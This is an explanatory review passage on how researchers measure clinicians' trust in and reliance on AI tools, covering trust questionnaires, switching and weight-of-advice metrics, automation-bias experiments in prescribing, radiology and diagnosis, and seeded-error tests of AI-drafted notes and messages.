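The main dispute is whether trust and distrust can be combined into a single score. Jian and colleagues treated them as opposites because words that some people rated as close to trust were rated by others as far from distrust, with a correlation of about −0.95. But that result concerns the meanings of words, and does not show that people who rate a real system high on trust after using it will also rate it low on distrust. *To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 1,485 participants, who watched trustworthy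 and untrustworthy AI systems and rated them. Their ratings suggested separate dimensions for trust and distrust and did not fit a single one. Part of the split may come from the questionnaire's wording, since answers to negative statements often group together whatever the subject.

The distinction between trust and distrust matters for clinicians. Dr Amin rated her confidence and her wariness both at 5, which is sensible for a tool that is usually right. In the single score, her wariness counts as a lack of trust. Separate averages of 4.9 for trust and 3.0 for distrust describe her attitude better.

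The way Jian and colleagues built the scale has also drawn criticism. Expert reviewers for the HRI Scale Database's *Trust in Automation* (2025) note that the published account doesn't explain how the groups of words became statements, or whether anyone tested the statements. They also suspect that the groups came from the ratings of trust between people. The 1998 report supports this suspicion. The statement about underhanded behaviour came from "sneaky" and "steal", which are next to each other in the diagram for trust between people but not in the one for trust in machines. That origin may be why some statements suit a colleague better than software.

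Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues, in *Positive bias in the ‘Trust in Automated Systems Survey’?*, found evidence that the scale is skewed towards positive ratings. An average above the midpoint is therefore weak evidence that clinicians trust a tool, and it is safer to compare two tools or two periods. The familiarity statement can still distort these comparisons. If Dr Amin's familiarity rating rose from 1 to 7 over her first months and her other ratings stayed the same, her score would rise by 6 / 12 = 0.5 points, and researchers comparing her scores before and after would conclude that her trust had grown.

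Jian and colleagues presented the scale as a proposal. They suggested validating it by making a system worse and checking whether people both relied on the system less and rated it lower.

### Trust in a single text

Some studies replace the questionnaire with one question about each document. Mehri, Nadalini and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, compared 292 pairs of summaries from a Dutch academic hospital. A physician wrote one summary in each pair, and Epic's hospital course tool, running on GPT-4o, generated the other, which nobody edited. Two clinicians from a pool of eight read each pair without knowing which was which and answered yes or no to the question "Would you trust this discharge summary for routine clinical use?"

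Both reviewers trusted the physician's text in 279 cases (95.5%) and the AI text in 249 (85.3%). They both rejected nine AI texts and no physician texts. Requiring both reviewers to trust a text makes the gap look larger than it is for a single reader. Individual reviewers trusted the physicians' texts in 571 of 584 votes (97.8%) and the AI texts in 532 of 584 (91.1%).

Such a rating measures whether a clinician finds a document acceptable. The reviewers did not have the patients' full records, so they could judge only whether a text seemed complete and consistent. A reviewer of Mrs Hale's discharge summary could not have known that apixaban was missing unless other details in the text suggested it. The reviewers identified no hallucinations, but for the same reason this is weak evidence that there were none. Mehri and colleagues point out that the next doctor often reads a discharge summary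 without the full record too. The rating is therefore a realistic measure of how readers will receive the text, but it doesn't show whether they are right to trust it.

It doesn't measure trust in the tool either, since reviewers had never used it and were not told which texts came from it. They may have guessed, as clinicians in the group's earlier research usually could. Quality ratings don't fully explain the gap. Total scores and correctness did not differ between the two kinds of text, although reviewers found the AI texts less complete. Mehri and colleagues conclude that perceived trustworthiness and quality are related but distinct. The hospital now gives physicians the AI text as a draft that they must review and edit, and a reader's yes or no cannot be used to predict how carefully physicians will do that.

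### Agreement, switching and weight of advice

Researchers can observe reliance directly by comparing a person's decisions with the AI's advice. The simplest measure is the agreement fraction, the share of all decisions that match the advice. It requires no extra work from participants, but people who agree with the advice would often have reached the same conclusion without it.

To separate influence from coincidence, researchers ask for a decision before and after the advice. Psychologists developed this method, the judge-advisor framework, to study advice between people. The switch fraction, as *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) defines it, uses only the decisions where the person and the AI disagreed at first:

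switch fraction = decisions changed to match the advice / decisions with initial disagreement

If Dr Amin disagrees with the software in 10 of 50 cases and switches to its answer in 6 of them, her switch fraction is 60%. If she keeps her answer in the 40 cases where they agreed, her agreement fraction is (40 + 6) / 50 = 92%.

Some decisions are numbers, and a person can move part of the way towards the advice. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes weight of advice as a measure of how far people shift:

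weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose Dr Amin first puts Mrs Hale's yearly risk of stroke without an anticoagulant at 4%, the software gives 8%, and she settles on 7%. Her weight of advice is (7 − 4) / (8 − 4) = 0.75. A weight of 0 would mean she ignored the advice, and 1 would mean she adopted it completely. The formula fails when the first estimate equals the advice, because the denominator is zero. It also exaggerates small movements when the two are close. If Dr Amin had started at 7.8% and ended at 7.5%, her weight would be −0.3 / 0.2 = −1.5.

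None of these measures accounts for whether the advice was right. If Mrs Hale's true risk were 5%, a weight of 0.75 would mean that Dr Amin's final estimate was less accurate than her first.

### Opening the source

Looking at the original notes is the most natural sign that a clinician is judging an AI summary independently. EHR logs and eye trackers can show whether Dr Amin opened the hospital's discharge summary and looked at the line about apixaban.

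These are signs of checking, but neither proves it. Dr Amin may open a note and close it two seconds later, or look at the right line while thinking about her next patient. Not opening a note isn't always careless, since a doctor who saw the patient last week may already know what it contains. Dr Amin could also check a note and still miss something important in it. If the AI summary links its statement about the ulcer to the discharge summary, she could confirm the ulcer in the first paragraph and stop reading before she reaches the apixaban.

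The overall rate at which clinicians open sources also reveals little about whether they check the right summaries, so researchers can compare the rates for sound and faulty ones. If clinicians open the sources for 20% of both, they are probably checking by habit or at random. If they open them for 20% of the sound summaries and 60% of the faulty ones, something in the faulty text is alerting them. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, people who made more use of the underlying evidence reported relying on the AI less, so opening a source may reflect doubt as well as diligence.

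### Why agreement can't show good judgement

Suppose two doctors each answer 20 yes-or-no questions with advice from an AI system that is right 16 times. Dr Amin follows all 16 right answers and rejects the 4 wrong ones. Her colleague follows the 4 wrong answers and 12 of the right ones. Both agree with the system 80% of the time, but Dr Amin gets all 20 questions right and her colleague gets only 12. A third doctor could ignore the advice and still give the same answer as the system 80% of the time.

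A common improvement is to count how often people follow right advice and reject wrong advice. But if researchers combine the two into one figure, it depends mostly on the more common kind of advice, usually the right kind. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations to the advice raised overall appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. Yet participants overrode wrong advice 37.7% of the time with explanations and 40.0% without, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

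Even separate figures for right and wrong advice include coincidence. As *Explain To Decide* (2023) notes, a person who follows right advice may have recognized that it was right or may simply have had the same answer already. Two newer measures avoid this by using only cases where the first answer and the advice differed and one of them was right:

- Relative AI reliance (RAIR) is the share of a user's wrong first answers that they correct after right advice.
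- Relative self-reliance (RSR) is the share of a user's right first answers that they keep after wrong advice.

Ideally, RAIR and RSR would both be 100%. Someone who always follows the AI's advice has an RAIR of 100% and an RSR of 0%, and someone who always ignores it has the reverse. Ten of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used this approach. Twenty of the 22 tested lay people or crowd workers, often on tasks outside their expertise, so these measures have mostly been used with people unlike clinicians.

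### A test with 46 physicians

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, applied both measures to 46 physicians who work with skin conditions. Each physician answered 16 multiple-choice dermatology questions, for 736 decisions in total. They first answered alone, then saw an answer from CORA, a system that searches guidelines and a textbook and cites the passages it uses. The physicians marked whether each passage supported CORA's answer, then kept or changed their own.

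Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The published totals make it possible to work out what happened to all 736 decisions:

| First answer | CORA's answer | Final answer right | Final answer wrong | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 110 | 61 | RAIR = 110 / 171 = 64.3% |
| Right | Wrong | 31 | 17 | RSR = 31 / 48 = 64.6% |
| Right | Right | 467 | 6 | Neither |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 | 44 | Neither |

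Physicians accepted about two-thirds of the corrections they needed (RAIR) and resisted about two-thirds of the errors that could have misled them (RSR). Chanda and colleagues take this as evidence against simple deference, which would have produced a high RAIR and an RSR close to zero. But the rise in accuracy does not show the 17 right answers that physicians gave up after wrong advice, or the six that they changed even though CORA agreed with them.

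The table also shows that a physician can score well on accuracy by deferring to the tool. CORA was right in 171 + 473 = 644 cases, so a physician who always copied it would have scored 87.5%, better than the physicians did with their own judgement. They got more answers wrong by rejecting right advice (61) than by accepting wrong advice (17), so under-reliance was the more common problem in this test. The study didn't measure how much harm each mistake would do to a patient, and a hospital might reasonably worry more about a tool that leads doctors to abandon correct decisions.

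CORA may not account for all of the accuracy gain. Everyone answered alone first, and a second look might have helped even without advice. The physicians also had no other reference material, so the study can't show whether CORA was better than an ordinary search of the guidelines.

### When a citation seems to support the answer

Chanda and colleagues then split both measures by whether the physician had judged at least one citation to support CORA's answer:

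| Physician's view of the citations | RAIR: wrong answers corrected | RSR: right answers kept |
|---|---|---|
| At least one supports the answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 8 of 23 (34.8%) |
| None supports the answer | 17 of 50 (34.0%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

Physicians almost always resisted a wrong answer when they saw no support for it, but when they thought a citation supported it, they gave up their own right answer in 15 of 23 cases. The overall RSR of 64.6% averages these two very different rates, so it describes neither situation well.

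Following an answer that seems well supported can be reasonable. Among 192 questions that three physicians rated, CORA's answers were correct 92.9% of the time when most of the physicians thought they were supported, and 65.8% of the time when most did not. Apparent support was a useful signal on average, which may be why it was persuasive even when it was misleading. Chanda and colleagues suggest that a passage about the right disease or drug can make an answer look proven even if the passage lacks the evidence needed to settle the question.

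The result is an association, since the study did not randomly assign good or bad citations. Physicians also rated the citations after seeing CORA's answer, so a plausible wrong answer might have persuaded them first and made the citation look supportive, although they were instructed to judge the two separately. The 95% confidence intervals are 17.2% to 52.6% for the 8 of 23 and 79.2% to 100% for the 23 of 25. These don't overlap, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole difference, but its size is uncertain because the groups are small.

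The study also used examination-style questions rather than record summaries. A chart summary is drawn from the patient's own record, so Dr Amin can often check a statement word for word. That may make false support rarer, but it wouldn't prevent it. For example, the January clinic note would support an outdated statement that Mrs Hale takes apixaban, and Dr Amin couldn't tell from the note that the drug was later stopped.

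### Applying these measures to record summaries

Both RAIR and RSR require a first answer, and Dr Amin doesn't have one when the summary is the first thing she reads about a patient. Researchers could ask her to read the chart and make a decision before reading the summary, but then she would already know the chart when she read it. Comparing separate groups avoids this problem, but it can't show which of the clinicians misled by a faulty summary would have been right without it.

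Measures of reliance can also miss errors caused by omissions. If a summary leaves out the stopped apixaban, it gives Dr Amin no wrong advice to resist. She treats the cough, her decision is consistent with the summary, and a measure of agreement would count it as a success for the tool. Her case is most like the 44 in the dermatology study in which the physician and CORA were both wrong, which neither RAIR nor RSR includes. Such cases may matter most for a doctor who has never met the patient.

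## What experiments show about automation bias in medicine

Experiments on automation bias compare error rates under different conditions, so they don't need to record each clinician's answer before they see advice. In the standard design, researchers randomly assign each participant some cases with no advice, some with correct advice and some with wrong advice. If participants make more errors with wrong advice than with none, the wrong advice caused the extra errors. Without the no-advice condition, researchers can't separate those errors from the ones participants would have made anyway.

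In *Automation bias* (2011), Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt reviewed studies from several fields, with a focus on healthcare. Most of the studies found that people performed better overall with decision support, but they often overlooked the new errors such systems can introduce. When the reviewers pooled results on wrong advice, the risk ratio was 1.26, so wrong advice made a wrong decision 26% more likely. For example, clinicians who would get 40 of 100 cases wrong on their own would get about 50 wrong with wrong advice.

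In a later experiment, Goddard's team measured how often clinicians gave up a right answer, which a higher error rate doesn't show. General practitioners chose drugs for invented patients before and after seeing advice. They switched from a right choice to a wrong one in 5.2% of all cases, according to Patient Safety Solutions' *ISMPs Grissinger on Overreliance on Technology* (2019). The figure is small partly because most cases don't allow such a switch, which requires a right first choice and wrong advice. If a doctor starts out right in half the cases and the advice is wrong in 30%, she can make the switch in only about 15 cases out of 100, and 5.2 switches would be about a third of those.

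The review also helped establish the usual list of causes of automation bias. PSQH's *Understanding of Human Over-Reliance on Technology* draws on the review and on Parasuraman and Manzey for three causes: people prefer the path of least mental effort, they overestimate the system's analytic ability, and they may put in less effort themselves. Complex tasks, multitasking, heavy workloads and time pressure should strengthen the preference for less mental effort, so automation bias should get worse as the work gets harder.

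### An experiment with prescribing alerts

Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, tested for automation bias in 120 Australian medical students in the last two years of their degree. Each student worked through nine scenarios in simulated prescribing software. Each scenario described a patient and listed medicines to prescribe, one of which was clearly unsafe for them. A pharmacist rated the error of prescribing that medicine as potentially lethal in one scenario, serious in five and significant in three.

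In three of the nine scenarios, the software correctly warned about the unsafe medicine. In another three, it missed the unsafe medicine and gave a false warning about a safe one, so a student could make an omission error, a commission error or both. In the last three, the alerts were off, and the students knew it. In every scenario, they could look up any medicine in a standard drug reference built into the software. The researchers had told them that the alerts were highly accurate but occasionally wrong, and to always double-check with the reference.

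| Error | No alerts | Correct alerts | Wrong alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omission: prescribed the unsafe medicine | 49.1% | 8.3% | 77.8% |
| Commission: withheld a safe medicine | 7.4% | 5.3% | 64.3% |

Students missed almost half of the unsafe medicines without any alerts, so wrong alerts can't account for the whole 77.8%. Comparing wrong alerts with correct ones would exaggerate the harm. Those two conditions differ by 69.5 percentage points, but 40.8 of those points reflect the benefit of correct alerts, and only 28.7 reflect errors that wrong alerts added. The baseline matters much less for commission errors, because students rarely withheld a safe medicine without alerts. False warnings account for 56.9 of the 64.3 points.

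The results are also easy to misread because the paper's abstract gives percentage-point differences as plain percentages. In the simpler scenarios, for example, omission errors rose from 45.8% to 79.2%. The abstract gives this as a 33.3% increase, but the relative increase was 73%.

On these figures, an alert system could miss more than half of unsafe medicines and still reduce omission errors overall. If the system flags a share *p* of unsafe medicines, students miss 8.3% of the flagged ones and 77.8% of the others. The total falls below the unaided 49.1% once *p* exceeds 28.7 / 69.5, or about 41%. The calculation leaves out false warnings and assumes that students would react to a missing alert in the same way however often alerts were missing. In practice, they would probably check less as the system got better.

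Lyell and colleagues tested whether harder work makes automation bias worse by varying the scenarios from three medicines to eight and interrupting some students with a dose calculation. Neither change had a significant effect on errors when the alerts were wrong. The researchers had expected complexity to matter, but the simple and complex scenarios may have been too similar, since students without alerts missed nearly half the errors in both. The interruptions were also mild, because half-finished orders stayed on the screen and reminded students where they had stopped.

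Still, the bias appeared without a time limit or a second task. This is evidence against the view, common in human-factors research, that automation bias occurs only when people are multitasking. A longer appointment might therefore not be enough to make Dr Amin check Mrs Hale's summary.

The students had little prescribing experience and their mistakes harmed nobody, so the rates don't apply to practising doctors. The software was also described as "highly accurate", but it gave wrong alerts in half of the scenarios where it gave any. Students who noticed this would have become warier than users of a real system that rarely makes mistakes.

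### Whether people who miss errors invest less effort

Two follow-up analyses of the same experiment tested an explanation that matters for AI summaries. The first, from 2018, tested whether overload causes automation bias. *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors* (Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera, 2019) reports that, in that analysis, students who made omission errors had a significantly lower cognitive load than those who didn't, while there was no difference for commission errors.

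A low workload score after using a tool can therefore accompany missed errors. Low effort may have caused the students to miss them, as the researchers believe. But missing errors could also have kept the students' load low, because a student who spots a dangerous interaction then has to think about what to do. The load measurements alone can't show which explanation is right.

The second analysis is more direct, because the software logged every time a student opened the drug reference. Lyell and colleagues excluded the interrupted scenarios, leaving 240 scenarios in each condition. For each scenario, they checked whether the student had opened the entry for the unsafe medicine.

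| | No alerts | Correct alerts | Wrong alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opened the entry for the unsafe medicine | 47.1% | 44.2% | 15.4% |
| Missed the error after opening it | 35.4% | 7.5% | 45.9% |
| Missed the error without opening it | 57.5% | 9.0% | 82.8% |

When the software failed to flag the unsafe medicine, students were a third as likely to look it up as when they had no alerts. They still looked up the safe medicine that triggered the false warning in 48.9% of the scenarios where that warning appeared. The alerts seem to have made students more likely to check whatever the software flagged and less likely to check anything else. A summary may likewise lead clinicians to check the sentences it contains rather than look for what is missing.

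Correct alerts also reduced checking. In scenarios where students opened the reference, they spent an estimated 34% of their time on it without alerts and 18.2% with correct alerts. They missed far fewer errors with correct alerts, so they no longer needed most of the checking they skipped. With wrong alerts, they spent 26.6% of their time on the reference and missed more errors than without alerts. If the study had recorded only time in the reference, both reductions would have looked like time saved.

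Opening the reference less often probably explains only part of the harm. Wrong alerts raised the omission rate in these scenarios from 47.1% to 77.1%. If students with wrong alerts had opened the right entry as often as they did without alerts, and the error rates in the table had stayed the same, the omission rate would have been about 65%. Opening the entry less often thus accounts for about 12 of the 30 extra percentage points, or 7 if the calculation uses the error rates from the condition without alerts. Much of the difference therefore lies in how students thought about the medicines. Some students who didn't look up the unsafe medicine recognized the danger from what they already knew, but far fewer did so when the software had raised no warning than when they worked without alerts.

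Such a breakdown assumes that checking affects errors, which the experiment can't establish. The researchers randomized the alerts, so the alerts caused the difference in how much students checked. But they did not randomize the checking itself, and students who opened the reference may also have been more careful or known more pharmacology.

Researchers call it "looking but not seeing" when someone opens the right information and still makes the error. Among students who opened the unsafe medicine's entry, 45.9% still missed the problem when the alerts were wrong, compared with 35.4% when there were no alerts. The higher figure is based on only 37 openings, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Some students probably just found the entries hard to apply to a patient.

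### Mammography with a simulated AI

For years, the best-known evidence that automation bias also affects specialists came from radiology. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a suggested BI-RADS category (a standard rating of how suspicious the image looks). According to Sánchez, the first 10 suggestions were all correct, to make the system credible. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

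| Radiologists' experience | Correct rating with a right suggestion | Correct rating with a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group correctly read fewer than half of the mammograms that the system had labelled wrongly. Each of the three groups also rejected nearly a fifth of the system's correct suggestions, so none was simply copying it.

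The 60-point drop among the inexperienced readers, like the 69.5-point difference in the prescribing experiment, compares results with wrong advice to results with right advice. It therefore combines the loss of helpful advice with the harm done by wrong advice. The 12 mammograms may also have been harder to rate than the others. The researchers would have needed readings without suggestions to find out how many the radiologists would have rated correctly by themselves.

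The experiment also used no real AI. The researchers made up the suggestions and presented them as the output of a new product. This let them control which suggestions were wrong, but 12 errors in 40 is far above the rate of systems in clinical use, and no woman's treatment depended on the readings. The experiment is good evidence that radiologists can be misled by suggestions they believe come from AI, but its percentages don't predict how often that happens in a screening programme.

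*Automation bias in action*, a 2026 eye-tracking study, compared how ten readers from the British breast-screening service interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. According to Sánchez, when the AI missed a cancer and gave no prompt, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they detected) was 39%, compared with 71% for the same cancers when they read without AI.

The sample was small, and the researchers deliberately included many AI errors. But the result was in the same direction as in the prescribing experiment, which used a different task and tested students instead of specialists. Both results concern problems that a system failed to flag, the closest this research comes to testing missing content in a summary.

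Evidence from ordinary care is harder to interpret. *Black Box Warning*, an article about language models in infectious disease consultations, cites a study of computer-read electrocardiograms. Clinicians accepted the computer's false diagnosis of atrial fibrillation in about a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary drugs for heart rhythm or clotting. But the clinicians always saw the computer's reading, so nobody knows how many would have misread the same tracings without it.

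### Physicians trained in AI

By 2025, researchers could test for automation bias with a language model that physicians already used. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically.

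Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, using conventional resources and, if they chose, recommendations from GPT-4o. The 22 physicians in the control group received unaltered, error-free recommendations. For the other 22, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. Three physicians who didn't know which group each participant was in scored the answers on the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, and the proposed next steps.

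| Outcome | Error-free advice | Advice with errors in three cases | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| Correct first-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

These differences probably understate the effect of a wrong recommendation. Three of the six cases in the second group had no planted error. If physicians did as well on those as the control group, the gap in reasoning scores on the three cases with errors was about 28 points. Some physicians also never looked at the advice. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of physicians in each group consulted ChatGPT.

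The trial shows that these physicians could still be misled after 20 hours of instruction, including practice in judging AI output. It can't show whether the training helped, because everyone had taken the course. Untrained physicians might also have lost 14 points, or they might have lost 30.

The trial also had no group without AI. Physicians given flawed advice did worse than those given good advice, but they may still have done better than they would have alone, if the three sound recommendations helped more than the three faulty ones hurt.

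*Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (Hayden, Blanco and colleagues, 2026) describes a teaching exercise from July 2026 in which 185 second-year medical students ranked the possible diagnoses for a case, first unaided and then after using a chatbot. Accuracy improved for 65 students, worsened for 26 and stayed the same for 94. Students with the weakest first answers gained the most.

Hayden and colleagues found that both the students who improved and those who got worse rated the AI as more influential than did students whose accuracy stayed the same. They take this as a sign that students couldn't reliably tell helpful influence from harmful influence, consistent with automation bias. That interpretation goes a little further than the ratings support, because a student can correctly report that the chatbot changed her mind without claiming that it changed for the better. The exercise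 also had no control group, so some students may have changed their rankings just because they thought about the case again. Still, reporting only the average gain would have hidden the 26 students who got worse.

### Bias or reasonable deference

All these experiments face the objection that following a usually accurate aid is rational, even though it sometimes leads to an error. Suppose an aid is right in 90% of cases and a doctor in 75%, and she can't tell which of its answers are wrong. If she always follows it, she makes 10 errors per 100 cases instead of 25. She would have got some of those 10 cases right by herself. A researcher who studied only those cases would record automation bias in someone who had chosen the best available strategy. In the dermatology test by Chanda and colleagues, physicians would have scored higher by copying the system than they did by using their own judgement.

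The objection applies strongly to the mammography experiment, where trusting the system was a sensible response to misleading evidence. The radiologists had just seen ten correct suggestions in a row, and the researchers had given them no reason to expect that nearly a third of the rest would be wrong.

Large trials also show that a fallible aid can be worth having. Sánchez cites the Swedish MASAI trial, which randomized about 106,000 women to mammography screening with or without AI support. Radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with the AI and 5.0 without it. Cancers that surfaced between screening rounds, as missed ones tend to, were no more common with the AI (1.55 per 1,000 against 1.76), so any errors the AI induced did not lead the programme as a whole to miss more cancers.

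But the case for deference is weaker when the user can check. A check is worth making if its expected benefit exceeds its cost:

expected benefit = chance of an error × chance that the check reveals it × value of preventing the harm

Suppose Dr Amin needs one minute to read the latest hospital letter, 1 in 100 summaries omits an important change of medicine, and the letter would reveal the omission 60% of the time. If she would be willing to spend 500 minutes to prevent the resulting harm, the check is worth 0.01 × 0.6 × 500 = 3 minutes, so she should make it. If only 1 in 1,000 summaries had this fault, the check would be worth 18 seconds, and skipping it would be reasonable. Mrs Hale left hospital two months ago after a bleed, so the chance of an important change is far higher for her than average. Reasonable reliance on summaries therefore involves checking selectively, according to the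 patient's risk.

The prescribing experiment comes closest to separating bias from reasonable deference. The students had unlimited time, an authoritative reference in the same software, and an instruction to follow the reference whenever it disagreed with an alert. In 111 scenarios, students received a false warning and opened the reference entry that contradicted it, but they still withheld the safe medicine in 51 of them (45.9%). Without a false warning, students withheld safe medicines less than a tenth of the time. The accuracy of the alerts can't justify withholding the medicine in those 51 scenarios, because the students had better evidence on the screen and instructions to prefer it. Some may have opened the entry without reading it properly, which would be inattention more than excessive trust in the software. Others may have thought it safer to leave out a medicine when in doubt.

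The missed errors are weaker evidence of bias. The researchers had told the students that the alerts were highly accurate, so the students had reason to treat the absence of an alert as some evidence that a medicine was safe. They also had little to gain from another lookup, since the patients were fictional and everyone received the same two cinema vouchers. A doctor treating a real patient has more reason to check but less time.

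The tendency doesn't seem to be specific to machines. Sánchez describes an experiment in which physicians received the same incorrect advice, labelled as coming from either an AI system or a human expert. The advice reduced their accuracy by a similar amount under both labels. This fits both explanations, since people may also defer to a colleague sensibly or carelessly. It suggests that distrust of computers alone wouldn't protect a clinician who finds the advice hard to check.

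For a more decisive test, researchers could tell some clinicians that an aid is right 99% of the time and others that it is right 80% of the time, vary how quickly the source opens, and include both trivial and dangerous errors. Clinicians who defer reasonably would check more when the aid is less accurate, the source opens faster or the possible harm is greater. If clinicians' checking hardly changed, bias would better explain their deference.

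## Testing whether clinicians catch errors in AI text

In most experiments on automation bias, participants accept or reject a recommendation. A clinician reviewing an AI summary instead has to look for errors in a page of mostly correct text, without being told which lines to doubt. To measure how well clinicians do this, researchers plant errors, called seeded errors, in drafts, ask clinicians to edit the drafts as they would at work, and count the errors that remain. The catch rate is the share of seeded errors that clinicians correct or reject.

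### How to build a seeded-error test

The seeded errors should resemble the ones the tool makes. One of the chart summaries that Kahl and colleagues studied described the narrowing of a patient's heart valve as severe when it was moderate. That would make a good seeded error because it is plausible and could change the patient's treatment. The test should also include realistic omissions. *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care* found that scribes most often left out psychosocial context, normal findings and symptoms that patients reported, so a test that planted only wrong drug doses would not cover the most common omissions.

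Researchers also need to grade severity, since a busy doctor may reasonably leave a harmless slip alone. Williams and colleagues used a scale on which 2 means a potential need for extra treatment, 4 potential permanent harm and 7 potential death. The worst error they found scored 6, in a summary that attributed a patient's vertigo to a stroke when the diagnosis was migraine. It is safer to have independent clinicians assign the grades. For *RadMatch* (2026), researchers planted errors in radiology reports, intending each to be clinically significant, but the radiologists who read the reports judged 71% of the hallucinations insignificant.

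Removing a fact from a clinical note is harder than adding a false one, because the same fact often appears in several places. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tried 126 times to remove every trace of a fact from a note, and only 71 attempts passed their checks. In most of the others, the fact was still stated elsewhere or the note no longer read naturally. Suppose researchers delete the sentence saying that a patient's apixaban was stopped, but leave "off anticoagulation since March" under another heading. A doctor who doesn't report an omission has not missed an error, because the information is still in the note.

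Researchers also need to check the drafts they treat as error-free. Fox and colleagues compared clinicians' own notes for 98 consultations with the transcripts and found at least one material discrepancy in every note. If a participant corrected a discrepancy like this in a supposedly error-free draft, the correction would look like a false alarm.

Deciding how many drafts should contain errors is harder, because published error rates depend on who counts the errors and what standard they use. For *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), the same team put 142 consultations through three commercial scribes and used AI models to find and verify errors in the 565 notes. Under a strict standard, 31.3% of the notes had at least one verified failure. In a sample of the notes, the share ranged from 28% to 97% depending on the standard. In the survey *Ambient AI in primary care*,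 44% of 141 British general practitioners who used these tools said they found errors in 10–30% of their documentation, but they could report only the errors they had noticed.

Dangerous errors are much rarer, with only three in the 100 summaries that Williams and colleagues studied. For a test that contains only dangerous errors, about 3 faulty drafts in 100, rather than 30, would be realistic for those older models.

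The time limit should also be realistic. *For the record*, a review of voice tools in clinical documentation, cites a simulation in which clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit a draft note. A one-minute limit would force participants to skim such a note.

Each case needs a faulty and a sound version, and researchers should decide at random which one each participant sees.

Each correction also needs a score. Suppose a draft states that Mrs Hale takes apixaban. Dr Amin could respond in several ways:

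- She writes that the hospital stopped apixaban in March and that someone must decide whether to restart it. This is a full catch.
- She deletes the line. The false statement is gone, but the next reader won't learn that a decision is due, so she has replaced false content with missing content.
- She adds "confirm medicines with patient". This is a partial catch, since it may or may not lead someone to the truth.
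- She shortens the sentence and leaves the drug in. This is a miss, although she edited the faulty line.

Researchers should write these rules before the test and have two clinicians apply them without knowing who edited the draft.

Finally, drafts without planted errors let researchers count false alarms. A clinician who rewrote every line would catch many errors, but she would also spoil correct text and save no time. In 32 readings of reports without planted errors, radiologists in *RadMatch* logged only three errors. They had been searching for errors, so the result shows that careful readers can keep false alarms low, but it doesn't show how often busy readers raise false alarms.

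*Error Detection in Emergency Radiology Reports Using a Large Language Model* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) followed much of this procedure with ordinary radiology reports. Three readers checked that 200 reports were free of errors, and experts then planted 127 errors in half of them, at most two per report. Twelve radiologists read 50 of the correct reports and 50 of the faulty ones, which contained 64 errors. Residents found 51.6% and 53.1% of the errors, while more senior radiologists found 68.8% to 93.8%.

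Shen and colleagues deliberately used more errors than radiologists would normally see and called this a stress test. When they ran an AI checker on 800 real reports, it found 117 genuine errors, or about 15 per 100 reports, though it probably missed some. The test set had 64 per 100, and readers who find errors that often have good reason to keep looking.

### Twenty physicians and eighteen drafted replies

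*Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care* (Biro and colleagues, *npj Digital Medicine*, April 2025) reports the best-known test of whether clinicians catch errors in AI drafts. Twenty practising primary care physicians from 13 sites in the Baltimore–Washington area reviewed 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply that they could edit before "sending". Four of the 18 drafts contained errors.

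Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes the four errors. One draft misspelled the name of a medicine, and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. A third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The last mistook a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, for a stomach bug.

Of 20 physicians who reviewed AI-drafted patient messages, 13 to 15 failed to deal adequately with each error, according to epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025). On average, a physician missed two-thirds of the four faulty drafts, and only one physician corrected them all.

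Seven to nine of the 20 physicians (35% to 45%) sent each faulty draft without changing a word. Since 13 to 15 missed each error, at least four edited the draft and still left the error in. A hospital that counted only unedited drafts would have overlooked their mistakes.

The same physicians liked the tool. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* lists their answers to a survey after the task:

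| Statement about the AI drafts | Physicians who agreed |
|---|---|
| They were helpful | 95% |
| They were trustworthy | 90% |
| They reduced cognitive workload | 80% |
| They were safe to use | 75% |
| They were empathetic | 75% |
| They were accurate | 70% |

Fifteen physicians considered the drafts safe, and 19 sent at least one that still contained an error, so at least 14 must have done both. Their answers were understandable, since 14 of the 18 drafts were sound, but a favourable survey is weak evidence of safety. Sixteen physicians reported a lower workload, which could have come from typing less, checking less or both.

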